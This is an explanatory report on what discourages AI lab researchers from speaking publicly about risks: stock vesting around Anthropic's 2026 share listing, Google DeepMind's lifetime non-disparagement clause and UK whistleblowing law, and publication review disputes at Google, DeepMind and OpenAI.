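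This is good evidence that Anthropic's senior researchers can talk about human extinction without much fear for their equity. It is weaker evidence about other subjects, because the company talks about extinction too. In its filing to go public, it warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The two researchers were still blunter than the filing, which Mowshowitz (2026) thinks plays down the danger quite a lot (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a company spokesperson who responded to the row by calling for a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases.

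A harder test of Anthropic's tolerance would be a current employee saying publicly that the company had released a particular model against its testers' advice. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan comes closest, but it is as much about a problem the whole field has not solved as about his employer. Hubinger and Marks also lead teams and would be hard to replace. A junior tester in her second year has less reason to expect the same tolerance.

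### How equity deters speech

Equity can deter a researcher from criticizing the company publicly in three ways, even if the company never threatens vested stock. She may forfeit her unvested stock, the company may exclude her from tender offers while it is private, and her criticism may lower the value of the stock she keeps.

These losses differ greatly in size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tester has $2 million of vested stock and $2 million of unvested stock, and that she publishes a criticism that lowers the company's value by 0.1 per cent.

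| What happens | Her loss |
|---|---|
| The company dismisses her and she forfeits her unvested stock | $2 million |
| The company leaves her out of its share sales | Nothing at first, but she cannot turn $2 million of vested stock into money |
| Her vested stock falls by 0.1 per cent | $2,000 |

Losing the unvested stock would cost a researcher a thousand times as much as the fall in value, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of dismissal has the same expected cost as the certain fall. A researcher who hesitates to speak publicly for financial reasons should therefore worry mainly about keeping her job, and a rule protecting her from dismissal would help her far more than any assurance about the share price.

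The fall in value matters more to a critic's colleagues than to the critic. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. A 0.1 per cent fall would cost them $232 million, or about $44,000 each on average, though early staff probably hold far more than most. A critic who barely notices her own loss may still know that she has cost her friends money. Such losses could make colleagues less friendly to critics without any prompting from management.

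Research on accounting fraud gives some evidence that employee stock discourages whistleblowing. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), by the accounting scholars Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, examined stock options at American companies that had faced allegations of financial misreporting. An option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that price. Companies granted more options to non-executive employees while they were misreporting, and the misreporting companies that granted more were more likely to avoid allegations from whistleblowers.

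The authors interpret this as consistent with managers using options to discourage whistleblowing. But they could not assign options at random, and there are other explanations. One is that a company that inflates its profits usually has an inflated share price too, which makes options look like a cheap way to pay people. The study also leaves out frauds that never came to light, which are the cases where discouraging whistleblowers would have worked best.

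The result also applies only partly to AI labs. Accounting fraud is illegal, and exposing it can destroy much of a company's value, which is a serious deterrent to employees who hold stock. Options magnify the deterrent. If an employee can buy at $90 a share that trades at $100, a 10 per cent fall wipes out the whole $10 she could have made, while someone who owns the share outright loses only a tenth of its value. Most public criticism of an AI lab does far less damage. The tester would face a similar deterrent only if her news could ruin the company. If publishing the pathogen result cut the company's value by 20 per cent, she would lose $400,000 of her vested stock and might well hesitate to publish.

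There is no good way to separate the effect of Coxon's warning on Anthropic's valuation from everything else that moved investors before the company listed. At the time of the warning, Nolan reported that Anthropic might list at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Two months later it listed at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion. But AI shares had fallen in the meantime, and $83 was above the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic had proposed the week before.

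### What the stock-market listing changes

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed publicly to sell its shares (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), and they began trading on Nasdaq in mid-November. The listing should largely end the company's power to punish critics by excluding them from share sales.

She has to wait before she can sell freely. Companies going public usually have existing shareholders sign lock-up agreements, which bar them from selling for a time so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that non-founder directors and officers, and current and former staff and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. The filing capped these early sales at 10 per cent of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes'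 *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). More shares become eligible for sale on 15 December, on three dates in January and February, and in stages after each set of quarterly results over the following year.

These dates give the company much less leverage than a tender offer does, because the timetable is published and applies to critics and admirers equally. A former employee who wants to speak can also see when she will be able to sell her stock. She may still wait until then, so some criticism will probably come later than it otherwise would.

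Current staff gain less freedom, because insider-trading law bars them from trading on important nonpublic information. If the tester's pathogen result is serious enough to move the share price, she may not sell while it is secret, and once she has made it public she will get the lower price. Listed companies also commonly let staff sell only in short windows after financial results, and may require approval for each trade. These rules give managers some say over when an employee sells, though managers would find it hard to use this power against a critic who has left.

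The listing also brings a quiet period, during which American securities law restricts what a company may say to promote its shares. Lawyers commonly count it from the decision to go public until 25 days after the offering, which for Anthropic would be around 13 December 2026. A researcher who warns that the product may be dangerous is hardly promoting the shares, but company lawyers often tell all staff to avoid discussing the business in public, and employees may not know how much of that instruction the law requires. Anthropic filed confidentially in June, so Hubinger and Marks both posted during its quiet period. Marks's remark that he spoke only for himself was a sensible precaution, since the rules mainly cover statements made on the company's behalf.

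Staff who leave or lose their jobs after a company lists its shares still forfeit their unvested stock, which remains the most expensive deterrent to speaking out. The loss now feels more concrete because they can look up the stock's value every day. The prospect of causing a small fall in the price should deter them less, since such a fall is hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. On 20 November, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30, a drop of about a fifth that MarketWatch attributes largely to the amount of stock coming onto the market. A critic could hardly tell whether she had contributed a tenth of a per cent to a fall like that.

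The listing may encourage candour mostly by making people rich, since an employee with several million dollars in the bank can afford to lose the rest of her grant. If many more current and former Anthropic researchers speak out in 2027, as the lock-ups end, that would not prove that money had been keeping them quiet. Some will have left, as people often do once they can sell their shares, and former employees find it easier to criticise a company than current employees do.

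## Google DeepMind's lifetime non-disparagement clause, 2026

Many researchers who left Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, had signed a contract on joining that forbade them, at least on paper, to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. The dispute over this clause became public on 3 November 2026, when The Washington Post reported that staff were pressing Google to remove it.

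OpenAI asked employees for a promise of silence as they left, so Kokotajlo could refuse, at great risk to his savings. DeepMind researchers accepted the clause when they took the job, before they had seen anything to criticise, so they had no agreement left to refuse when they resigned.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that former DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori looked into other companies' terms and found no frontier lab with a clause as restrictive as DeepMind's. That may be true now, but until 2024 Anthropic also put non-disparagement terms in some employment contracts outside the United States.

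### How the clause came to light

Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She came to object to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing deal that Google and Amazon had signed with Israel. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that a senior manager refused to let her raise the deal at a team meeting. She then posted news articles about it on internal channels, and the company deleted the ones containing the word "genocide" for breaking a rule against aggressive language.

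In April 2026 Google signed a classified AI contract with the Pentagon, despite a petition to its chief executive from more than 600 employees. Liguori stopped working the next day, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She officially resigned on 20 October and criticised Google in interviews, knowing that her contract forbade it. She had always been ready to lose her job, but told Breese that "being sued by Google is different".

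Her colleagues then checked their own contracts and found the same clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that staff petitioned their bosses to remove it. The Post read one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Radar Digital notes that Google has not disclosed how many people signed.

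Google partly conceded. An executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer extended the ban beyond employment and that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Liguori's account of the deleted posts counts against that last claim, though the posts were about a military customer rather than the safety of a model.

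The concession is narrow, because the executive promised nothing to current staff. A new recruit presumably still may not criticise Google while she works there. The executive also announced the promise to employees, although it benefits former employees, who may have had to learn of it from the news, whereas OpenAI wrote to its former staff.

Employees want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts because executives' assurances leave them unsure what they may say, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). An English court may hold a company to a clear promise that someone has relied on, but the company can often withdraw such a promise by giving notice. New managers might also decide to enforce the clause against a particularly damaging critic.

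### What a clause does when nobody sues

One employee responded to Google's assurance by saying, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Google may not have intended that, since lawyers could have copied the clause from a template without anyone reviewing it, but the clause can still intimidate people.

There is some evidence that the clause discouraged staff from speaking publicly. The day after Liguori's resignation, the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch posted that DeepMind staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts. *Public still unaware of Google's complicity* (Ette Media, 2026) reproduces the post. However, the clause is hard to separate from other causes of fear, since employees who criticise their employer in a newspaper have good reason to stay anonymous whatever their contracts contain.

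The staff's account also suggests a limit to the clause's effect. Many seem to have learned or remembered that they had signed it only when they checked their contracts in October, and it can't have kept them quiet while they were unaware of it. It probably has the most effect on researchers who are seriously considering a public warning, because they or their lawyers will then reread the contract. So the clause may have had little influence on casual complaints but discouraged some of the people with the most important things to say.

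Even a very small chance of a lawsuit can be enough to keep a researcher quiet. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Google will sue her, and that defending the case would cost £200,000 (both numbers are invented). Her expected cost is only £2,000, but she would be taking a small risk of financial ruin to give a warning that mostly benefits other people. Keeping the clause costs Google almost nothing, and if nobody tests it, no judge will decide whether it is enforceable.

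Google can also use the clause without suing anyone. A letter from its lawyers quoting the clause would frighten most people, and the company could cite the clause when dismissing a current employee, who would then lose her unvested stock.

Liguori described the difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries", and her example should have narrowed that difference. Google does not appear to have sued her, and within about two weeks of her resignation it said it would not enforce the clause against people like her. But suing a new mother who had resigned over Gaza would have been a public relations disaster, and a less well-known critic could not be sure of the same restraint. A written release would reassure such a critic more than Google's failure to sue Liguori does.

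### What British law protects

The *Employment Rights Act 1996* already voids part of the clause in Britain. Whistleblowing rules that Parliament added in 1998 protect some disclosures and void contract terms that would prevent them.

A researcher is protected only if she discloses information and reasonably believes that doing so is in the public interest. She must also reasonably believe that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. The harm may be past, present or likely, and the law broken may be another country's, so a London researcher who reported that Google had broken California's AI transparency act could qualify. She is not protected if making the disclosure is itself a crime, which could exclude some details of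 classified military work.

The conditions then get stricter as she moves away from the company.

| Whom she tells | What else the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Her employer, or a lawyer from whom she is seeking advice | Nothing more |
| A regulator that the government has listed for the subject | She reasonably believes that the matter is within the regulator's remit and that what she says is substantially true |
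| Anyone else, such as a journalist | She reasonably believes it is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably in the circumstances. She must also have told her employer or the regulator already, or reasonably expect retaliation if she did, or, where no regulator is listed, reasonably expect her employer to hide or destroy the evidence |
| Anyone else, about an exceptionally serious failure | She reasonably believes it is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably in the circumstances |

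Section 43J of the Act makes any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer void "in so far as" it would prevent a disclosure that meets these conditions. Google therefore can't enforce the DeepMind clause against a researcher who makes a protected disclosure, and she can go to an employment tribunal if it punishes her for one. The clause still covers all her other criticism of the company.

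Suppose the tester with the pathogen result works at DeepMind. The result concerns public health, so the law protects her if she tells her manager. If the manager does nothing, she may have a good case for going to a journalist. A tribunal would still ask whether that was reasonable, given how serious the danger was, whom she told and what Google had done about her first report. It would almost certainly find it unreasonable to publish the instructions along with the warning. She might be able to go to the press at once if the failure was exceptionally serious, but she would learn whether a tribunal agreed only after she had spoken.

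Many other warnings about AI would probably get no protection:

- "The published safety report is thin" is an opinion about a public document. Unless the gaps point to a danger or a broken law, the clause still forbids it.
- "Google is racing recklessly", which is roughly what Coxon wrote about Anthropic and OpenAI, is a judgement about strategy, and a reckless strategy may be legal.
- "AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone" is a forecast, and British tribunals have read "likely" in this law to mean more probable than not. A lawyer might answer that people who face a one in ten chance of death are already in danger, but a personal estimate may not count as information at all.
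- "We should not sell AI to armies" is a moral objection to a trade that is usually lawful.

Liguori told Ette Media that Google had received internal and outside warnings that Project Nimbus could facilitate human rights violations. Because this is information, and she had already pressed executives about the project, she could argue that the law protected her in repeating it. She also said "I'm so disgusted by Google", which contains no information that would protect her.

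In another dispute, an AI engineer has brought a claim against Google that may clarify how the law treats protests of this kind. He argues that he was whistleblowing when he emailed and leafleted DeepMind colleagues about its work for the Israeli government, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC). He says Google forced him out, while the company concluded that he had resigned and disputes his account.

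Section 43J is well designed to limit confidentiality agreements because it protects the disclosure of inside facts about serious harm. It does much less to limit non-disparagement clauses, which mostly forbid opinions.

Google could give staff more legal protection for disclosing inside information, without waiting for Parliament. If an employer authorises a procedure for reporting to an outsider, the Act treats a report made that way as a report to the employer, which has the easiest conditions for protection. Google could therefore let staff take safety concerns to an outside evaluator such as METR, with legal protection, by adding a few sentences to its whistleblowing policy. It might reasonably limit this to evaluators that can keep its secrets.

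The UK's Employment Rights Act 2025 will void agreements that stop workers from making allegations of harassment or discrimination, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. The rule takes effect in 2027 and does not apply to existing agreements. A similar rule for AI risk would do little for DeepMind's current staff if it also exempted existing agreements.

### The union and the position in December 2026

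DeepMind staff had begun organising a union months before the clause became news. Fortune (2026) reported in May that their bid grew out of opposition to Google's military contracts. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body. After the talks, staff felt that nobody was taking them seriously. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported that on 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied for a ballot covering about 1,000 employees. They applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles union recognition disputes. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

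The organisers told Steinhorn they want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, particularly on technology that lets armies automate killing. That right would help researchers who object to a project, but those who want to warn the public about it also need a right to speak. Liguori, who took part in the union effort before she resigned, thinks AI regulation can't succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology develop before anyone else.

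The union may have trouble negotiating either right. DeepMind argues that bargaining would cover only matters such as holiday pay and hours. This argument has some merit, because a union that wins recognition through the committee can insist on negotiating pay, hours and holidays, but generally needs the employer's agreement to discuss anything else.

A union can still make speaking out less risky in other ways. It can pay for a lawyer, which matters a great deal to someone who mainly fears the cost of a lawsuit. It can also criticise Google through people who never signed the clause. John Chadfield, a national officer at the Communication Workers Union, told WIRED under his own name that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while the DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn did so anonymously.

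On 1 December Steinhorn reported that a union vote was coming soon and that Google was looking to change the lifetime clauses in existing contracts. She credits Liguori's campaign for this. Google's fear of losing researchers it can't easily replace probably helped too, and junior staff at a lab that could hire more easily might have achieved less. Google does not appear to have published the new wording. The change would matter much more if it also let current employees criticise the company, and if Google sent a written release to everyone who had already left.

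## Publication review at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, 2020 to 2026

The lifetime clause in DeepMind's contracts mattered most to people who had left or were about to, while publication review does more to limit current lab researchers. Most companies that employ scientists review their work, and much of this review is uncontroversial. The disputes at Google and OpenAI were about whether the company was using review to remove bad news.

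### How review works

AI labs rarely publish their review rules. Google's are the best known, because staff leaked so much about them in 2020 and 2021.

Google researchers who wanted to publish a paper submitted a draft for internal approval. The standard review checked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. In December 2020, Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had added a further review for "sensitive topics" that June. The new policy asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry, Covid-19, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

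Review times varied widely. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers needed two weeks. But Google Walkout for Real Change, a staff protest group, found that most approvals came just before the author's deadline and 41 per cent came after it, Vice reported. Reviewing one paper, on how AI models leak their training data, took more than 100 emails between the authors and the reviewers.

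A researcher whose company refuses to publish a draft can revise it, drop it or resign. Resigning helps only if the paper rests on public facts. If the tester with the pathogen result wrote it up and her lab refused to publish it, her confidentiality agreement would still bind her after she left. If she had instead written a survey of published research, she could resign and write another from the same sources, but she would have to start from scratch because the company normally owns what she wrote as its employee.

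The same duties apply to blog posts and social media, but less predictably. An agreement like xAI's makes no exception for short or informal writing, so a two-line post about an unreleased model needs permission, as a paper does. Opinions about public facts are harder to control, because no company can read every post in advance. Employees have to guess what would get them into trouble, and cautious ones will probably say less than the company would have allowed.

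### Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft described four risks of large language models: the money and electricity they use, the racism and sexism in their training data, the research effort they draw away from better approaches, and how easily their fluent text can fool people. Google's search engine already relied on such a model. The paper drew on published work and had 128 references, and Google did not complain that it gave away secrets.

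Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both sides' accounts. Gebru wrote that she had told the policy and public relations teams about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers. By her account, for two months those teams only asked for updates. A senior manager then called her to a meeting with about two and a half hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Her manager could read her the objections from a "privileged and confidential" document, but she was not supposed to know who had written them.

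Dean told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. The reviewers then decided that it ignored too much relevant research, including later work on much more efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru asked Google to name everyone the managers had consulted and give her their exact feedback, and said that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. Google treated this as a resignation and brought it forward, but she says the company fired her.

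Google's objections had some substance. The authors did not give two weeks' notice. Dean later told a staff meeting that it was wrong to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" when better figures existed, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Gebru replied that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the paper that data came from.

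But there is good evidence that Google applied its rules unusually strictly. If 41 per cent of approvals came after the deadline, few authors can have met the two-week requirement. According to a staff letter reported by VentureBeat (2020), Gebru's manager and a subject expert had approved the paper, and nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The draft also mentioned some of the work on efficiency and bias that Dean said it had disregarded, though it argued that this work did not go far enough. Conference reviewers can catch a thin literature review, and authors can fix one in an afternoon or two, so ordering the paper's withdrawal was much harsher than these faults called for.

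The paper became public despite the refusal. Bender, whom Google did not employ, had already given a copy to MIT Technology Review, and the paper came out in early 2021 without Google's name on it. Mitchell was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" because, she said, Google had ordered her name removed. An outside co-author is one of the few practical safeguards against a refusal, but labs seldom show outsiders the internal results that matter most.

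Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 for moving files out of the company, which she said she had done to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI labs on safety, notes that Google often presents dismissals like these as security or academic disputes. That description may be accurate in Mitchell's case, since almost any confidentiality agreement forbids moving internal files. But outsiders cannot tell whether Google would have dismissed an employee who had caused it less trouble for the same thing.

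### What Google's reviewers changed

Dave and Dastin found that Google had asked researchers on at least three papers in 2020 to avoid casting its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses YouTube videos. The draft raised "concerns" that these systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version says they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google products. A senior manager had told them to "take great care to strike a positive tone" but not to hide from the real challenges.

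A second paper softened a statement that Google Translate made mistakes. The third, on leaked training data, found that a language model could reproduce people's personal data and a page of a Harry Potter novel. After the review, the authors removed a statement that such leaks could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law.

One of those authors, Nicholas Carlini, emailed hundreds of colleagues in February 2021 to complain about edits he called "deeply insidious". He wrote that Google's lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and delete the words "breach" and "sensitive". Google denied trying to control the tone and said it had corrected legal terms that the authors had used inaccurately. That is a reasonable explanation for deleting "breach", which has a legal meaning that a computer scientist could easily get wrong, but it doesn't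 explain the objection to "dangers".

Later that month Dean admitted to staff that the sensitive topics policy "is and was confusing". He had asked a senior colleague, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules, and Ghahramani told the same meeting that Google needed to get comfortable with the discomfort of research that criticised it. Managers said that a questionnaire would assess each project's risk and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* says that the company revised its review process "to increase consistency and transparency" after "a prominent researcher left". The statement doesn't specify what reviewers may object to or how often they object.

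### DeepMind's embargoes

By 2025 Google had become more worried about helping its competitors. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish, with stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

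An embargo is easier to defend than a refusal to publish, because the public can eventually read the paper. It also limits what rivals gain, since a method is less useful to them after six months. But it works badly for research about risk, because labs replace their models so often that few people may still use a model by the time a paper on its failings appears. Exempting safety findings would fix this with little harm to Google, provided the papers left out details a competitor could copy.

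Some of the reported decisions had little to do with trade secrets. Researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Publishing the work on Google's models would mostly have embarrassed the company. Withholding the work on OpenAI's models is more puzzling, since bad news about a rival should help Google. Google may have wanted to give OpenAI time to fix the flaws, or to avoid a public quarrel in which OpenAI publicised flaws in Google's models.

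The stricter rules may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the research firm Zeki, which found that the lab was losing talent to its rivals while it was tightening its publication rules. Of those who left in the previous year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. That may be true for some people, but better pay and valuable stock probably explain more of the departures, since a researcher who mainly wanted to publish freely would be unlikely to have chosen OpenAI.

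### Departures from OpenAI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had led its policy research and then advised its executives on whether the world was ready for highly capable AI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted more time and freedom to publish, wanted to be less biased, and had done most of what he had set out to do there. He couldn't say which reason mattered most. He wrote that "the constraints have become too much" for him, though he thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's.

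Brundage's account is credible because he knew the rules from the inside and still recommended working at OpenAI. He said the company had become too prominent for him to publish on everything he cared about, which may help explain why review tends to get stricter. Readers treat a paper from a famous company as the company's position, so company reviewers have a reason to object even to a policy paper that contains no inside information.

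Brundage's departure note also shows that review did not suppress everything. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. He accepted that he would lose access to some information about the newest systems, but thought enough was public to make his case.

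The next dispute concerned jobs and the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025, frustrated by the limits on what he could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* cites Wired's report that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the economics team had left. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* cites Wired's finding that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about research suggesting that AI could be bad for the economy. OpenAI denied the accusation.

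The team's place in the company gave some reason to doubt that denial. Its head, Ronnie Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert on damage control. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That finding may well be right, but readers can't know whether the team could have published one showing that AI was putting people out of work.

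A New York Times article by Jasmine Sun, published in spring 2026, went further. The social scientist Kyle Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, summarises her report that Lehane had killed or sidelined research on five subjects:

- the environmental effects of AI
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between cities and the countryside
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
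- long-run economic forecasts

Sun's sources for this were anonymous, though much of the rest of her article was on the record. Lehane told her, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," which Saunders takes as describing the same pattern in kinder words. Lehane's answer makes some sense for long-run forecasts, since nobody has a reliable way to make them about such a new technology. It is much less convincing for the other four, because measuring how much electricity a data centre uses, or who uses a product, is clearly applied research.

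One source described the rule as releasing nothing about a problem "until we have a solution for it". Computer security researchers follow a milder version, giving a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it, but they set a deadline so that the company can't keep the flaw secret by failing to fix it. Without a deadline, the rule would keep the tester's pathogen result from the public for as long as the model remained dangerous.

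If Sun's sources are right, OpenAI stopped some of this work early, possibly before there was a draft to review. Google's sensitive topics policy could have had the same effect, since it sent researchers to lawyers and public relations staff before they started. A researcher who expects trouble may also choose an easier subject without asking anyone.

### Trade secrets, dangerous detail and reputation

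Companies review publications for different reasons, some more justified than others. At least in principle, what a reviewer removes shows which reason applied.

| Reason for the review | What the reviewer cuts | What should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Methods, data and model details that a rival could copy | The fact that the model failed a test, and how badly |
| Dangerous detail | Questions, answers and instructions that an attacker could reuse | The conclusion, with the proof going to a few people in confidence |
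| Reputation | Alarming words, product names and unwelcome conclusions | Whatever reflects well on the company |

Fear of lawsuits usually has the same effect on publication as concern for reputation. A lawyer who deletes a sentence saying that the company may be breaking privacy law protects the company from both lawsuits and bad press, and keeps the public from reading the sentence.

A lab's claim that a finding is confidential is less credible if the lab publishes the same kind of information when the news is good. If it reports that a new model refused every pathogen question, it can hardly claim that the number of refusals is a trade secret when the next model answers half of them. OpenAI has published how much time its products save workers, so it could not easily argue that research on how they affect workers is confidential in general.

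How long a lab withholds a paper also suggests why. Trade secrets lose value as rivals catch up, so a lab protecting them should be content with a delay. Instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous, so a lab worried about those should want to remove them permanently and would gain little from delaying the rest of the paper. If a lab shelves a whole paper indefinitely when cutting a few pages would have protected its secrets and kept attackers from learning anything, it is probably worried about how the paper makes it look.

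Outsiders can rarely apply these tests, because they see only the published version. They know what Google's reviewers changed because someone leaked drafts and emails. A lab could help by publishing how many papers it refused or delayed each year and on which of the three grounds. These figures would be self-reported, and reviewers would be tempted to cite trade secrets when the real concern was embarrassment, so an independent organisation would need to check a sample of the refused drafts.

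The labs have been reluctant to let outside evaluators report what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals. Labs and evaluators were discussing whether lab employees should watch the evaluators work and whether to bar evaluators from working at two labs at once.

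Trade secrets and evidence of risk can overlap, which is a real problem for the labs. To explain why a model's safeguards fail, an evaluator may need to describe how the lab trained it, and the training method may be the lab's most valuable secret. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap had led to arguments and redactions. Barring evaluators from working for two labs at once would address the fear of leaks without restricting what they write. Letting the lab edit the report would also address it, but the lab could then remove bad news. Drug trial sponsors often have a similar right to review results before the investigators publish them.

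### The bad news that labs do publish

Labs publish a good deal that makes them look bad. Google had the legal risks removed from "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" before publishing it, Dave and Dastin reported, but the paper kept its main finding that a language model can repeat parts of its training text. That finding was awkward for Google, whose search engine relied on a language model.

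Anthropic has published research in which users regretted personal decisions they had handed over to its model, Claude. It has also published an experiment in which junior engineers who used its coding tool were not much faster but understood their work less well. Saunders contrasts this with the studies that OpenAI reportedly dropped. He also notes that candour is part of Anthropic's brand and that the company, too, is selective about what it publishes. For example, the results of an internal staff survey became public in April 2026 only because someone leaked them.

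These examples show that review doesn't remove all bad news, but they are weaker evidence about what it does remove. According to Carlini, Google's lawyers had the authors delete references to Google's technology, so the published paper made the leaks look like the whole field's problem. A finding that a product already on sale was harming its users, with no fix in sight, would be a harder test of a lab's openness. Anthropic's study of regretted decisions comes closer to this than Google's paper does.

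### Why unpublished research is hard to count

Comparing labs by their number of safety papers would show how much work each does on the subject, but not whether reviewers let researchers say anything critical. Dean said in late 2020 that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers in a year on developing AI responsibly, among more than 1,000 projects in total. The recommendation paper would count as one of the 200 in either version.

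A count of published papers also leaves out the studies that labs shelve. Suppose two labs each publish 20 safety papers in a year, 15 reassuring and five worrying. The first lab ran 20 studies and published them all. The second ran 50 and shelved 30 worrying ones. Seventy per cent of the second lab's studies found a problem, compared with 25 per cent of the first lab's, but their publication counts are the same. An outsider would need a list of the studies each lab had begun to tell them apart, like the public register where drug companies list trials before they start.

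Even a complete list of unpublished studies would include many that no reviewer had blocked, because writing a paper takes weeks and researchers often have more pressing work. A current OpenAI researcher has written that the company does publish most of its work on catastrophic risks, and that staff have little incentive to write papers because the company rewards them more for improving products. A former employee has said that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished and that the company should release more of it. They may disagree partly because the former employee counted practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm as safety work.

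Staff also disagree about how often the company blocks papers. The current researcher had never met resistance when publishing work that drew attention to the risk of human extinction, but a former colleague had on several projects. The researcher had heard similar stories from people they trusted, and then accepted that OpenAI had probably blocked a number of papers and that they themselves had been lucky.

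A confidential survey of researchers would be better evidence than a handful of anecdotes. It could ask each person how many drafts they had submitted in the past year, how many the company had refused or changed, whether the changes affected the conclusions, and how many projects they had dropped because they expected a refusal. The last question would probably matter most and get the least reliable answers, since people forget ideas they never pursued. Many of the researchers whose answers matter most would not trust a survey run by the lab. If outsiders ran it, researchers who feared that answering would break their confidentiality agreements would not take part unless the lab gave them written permission.

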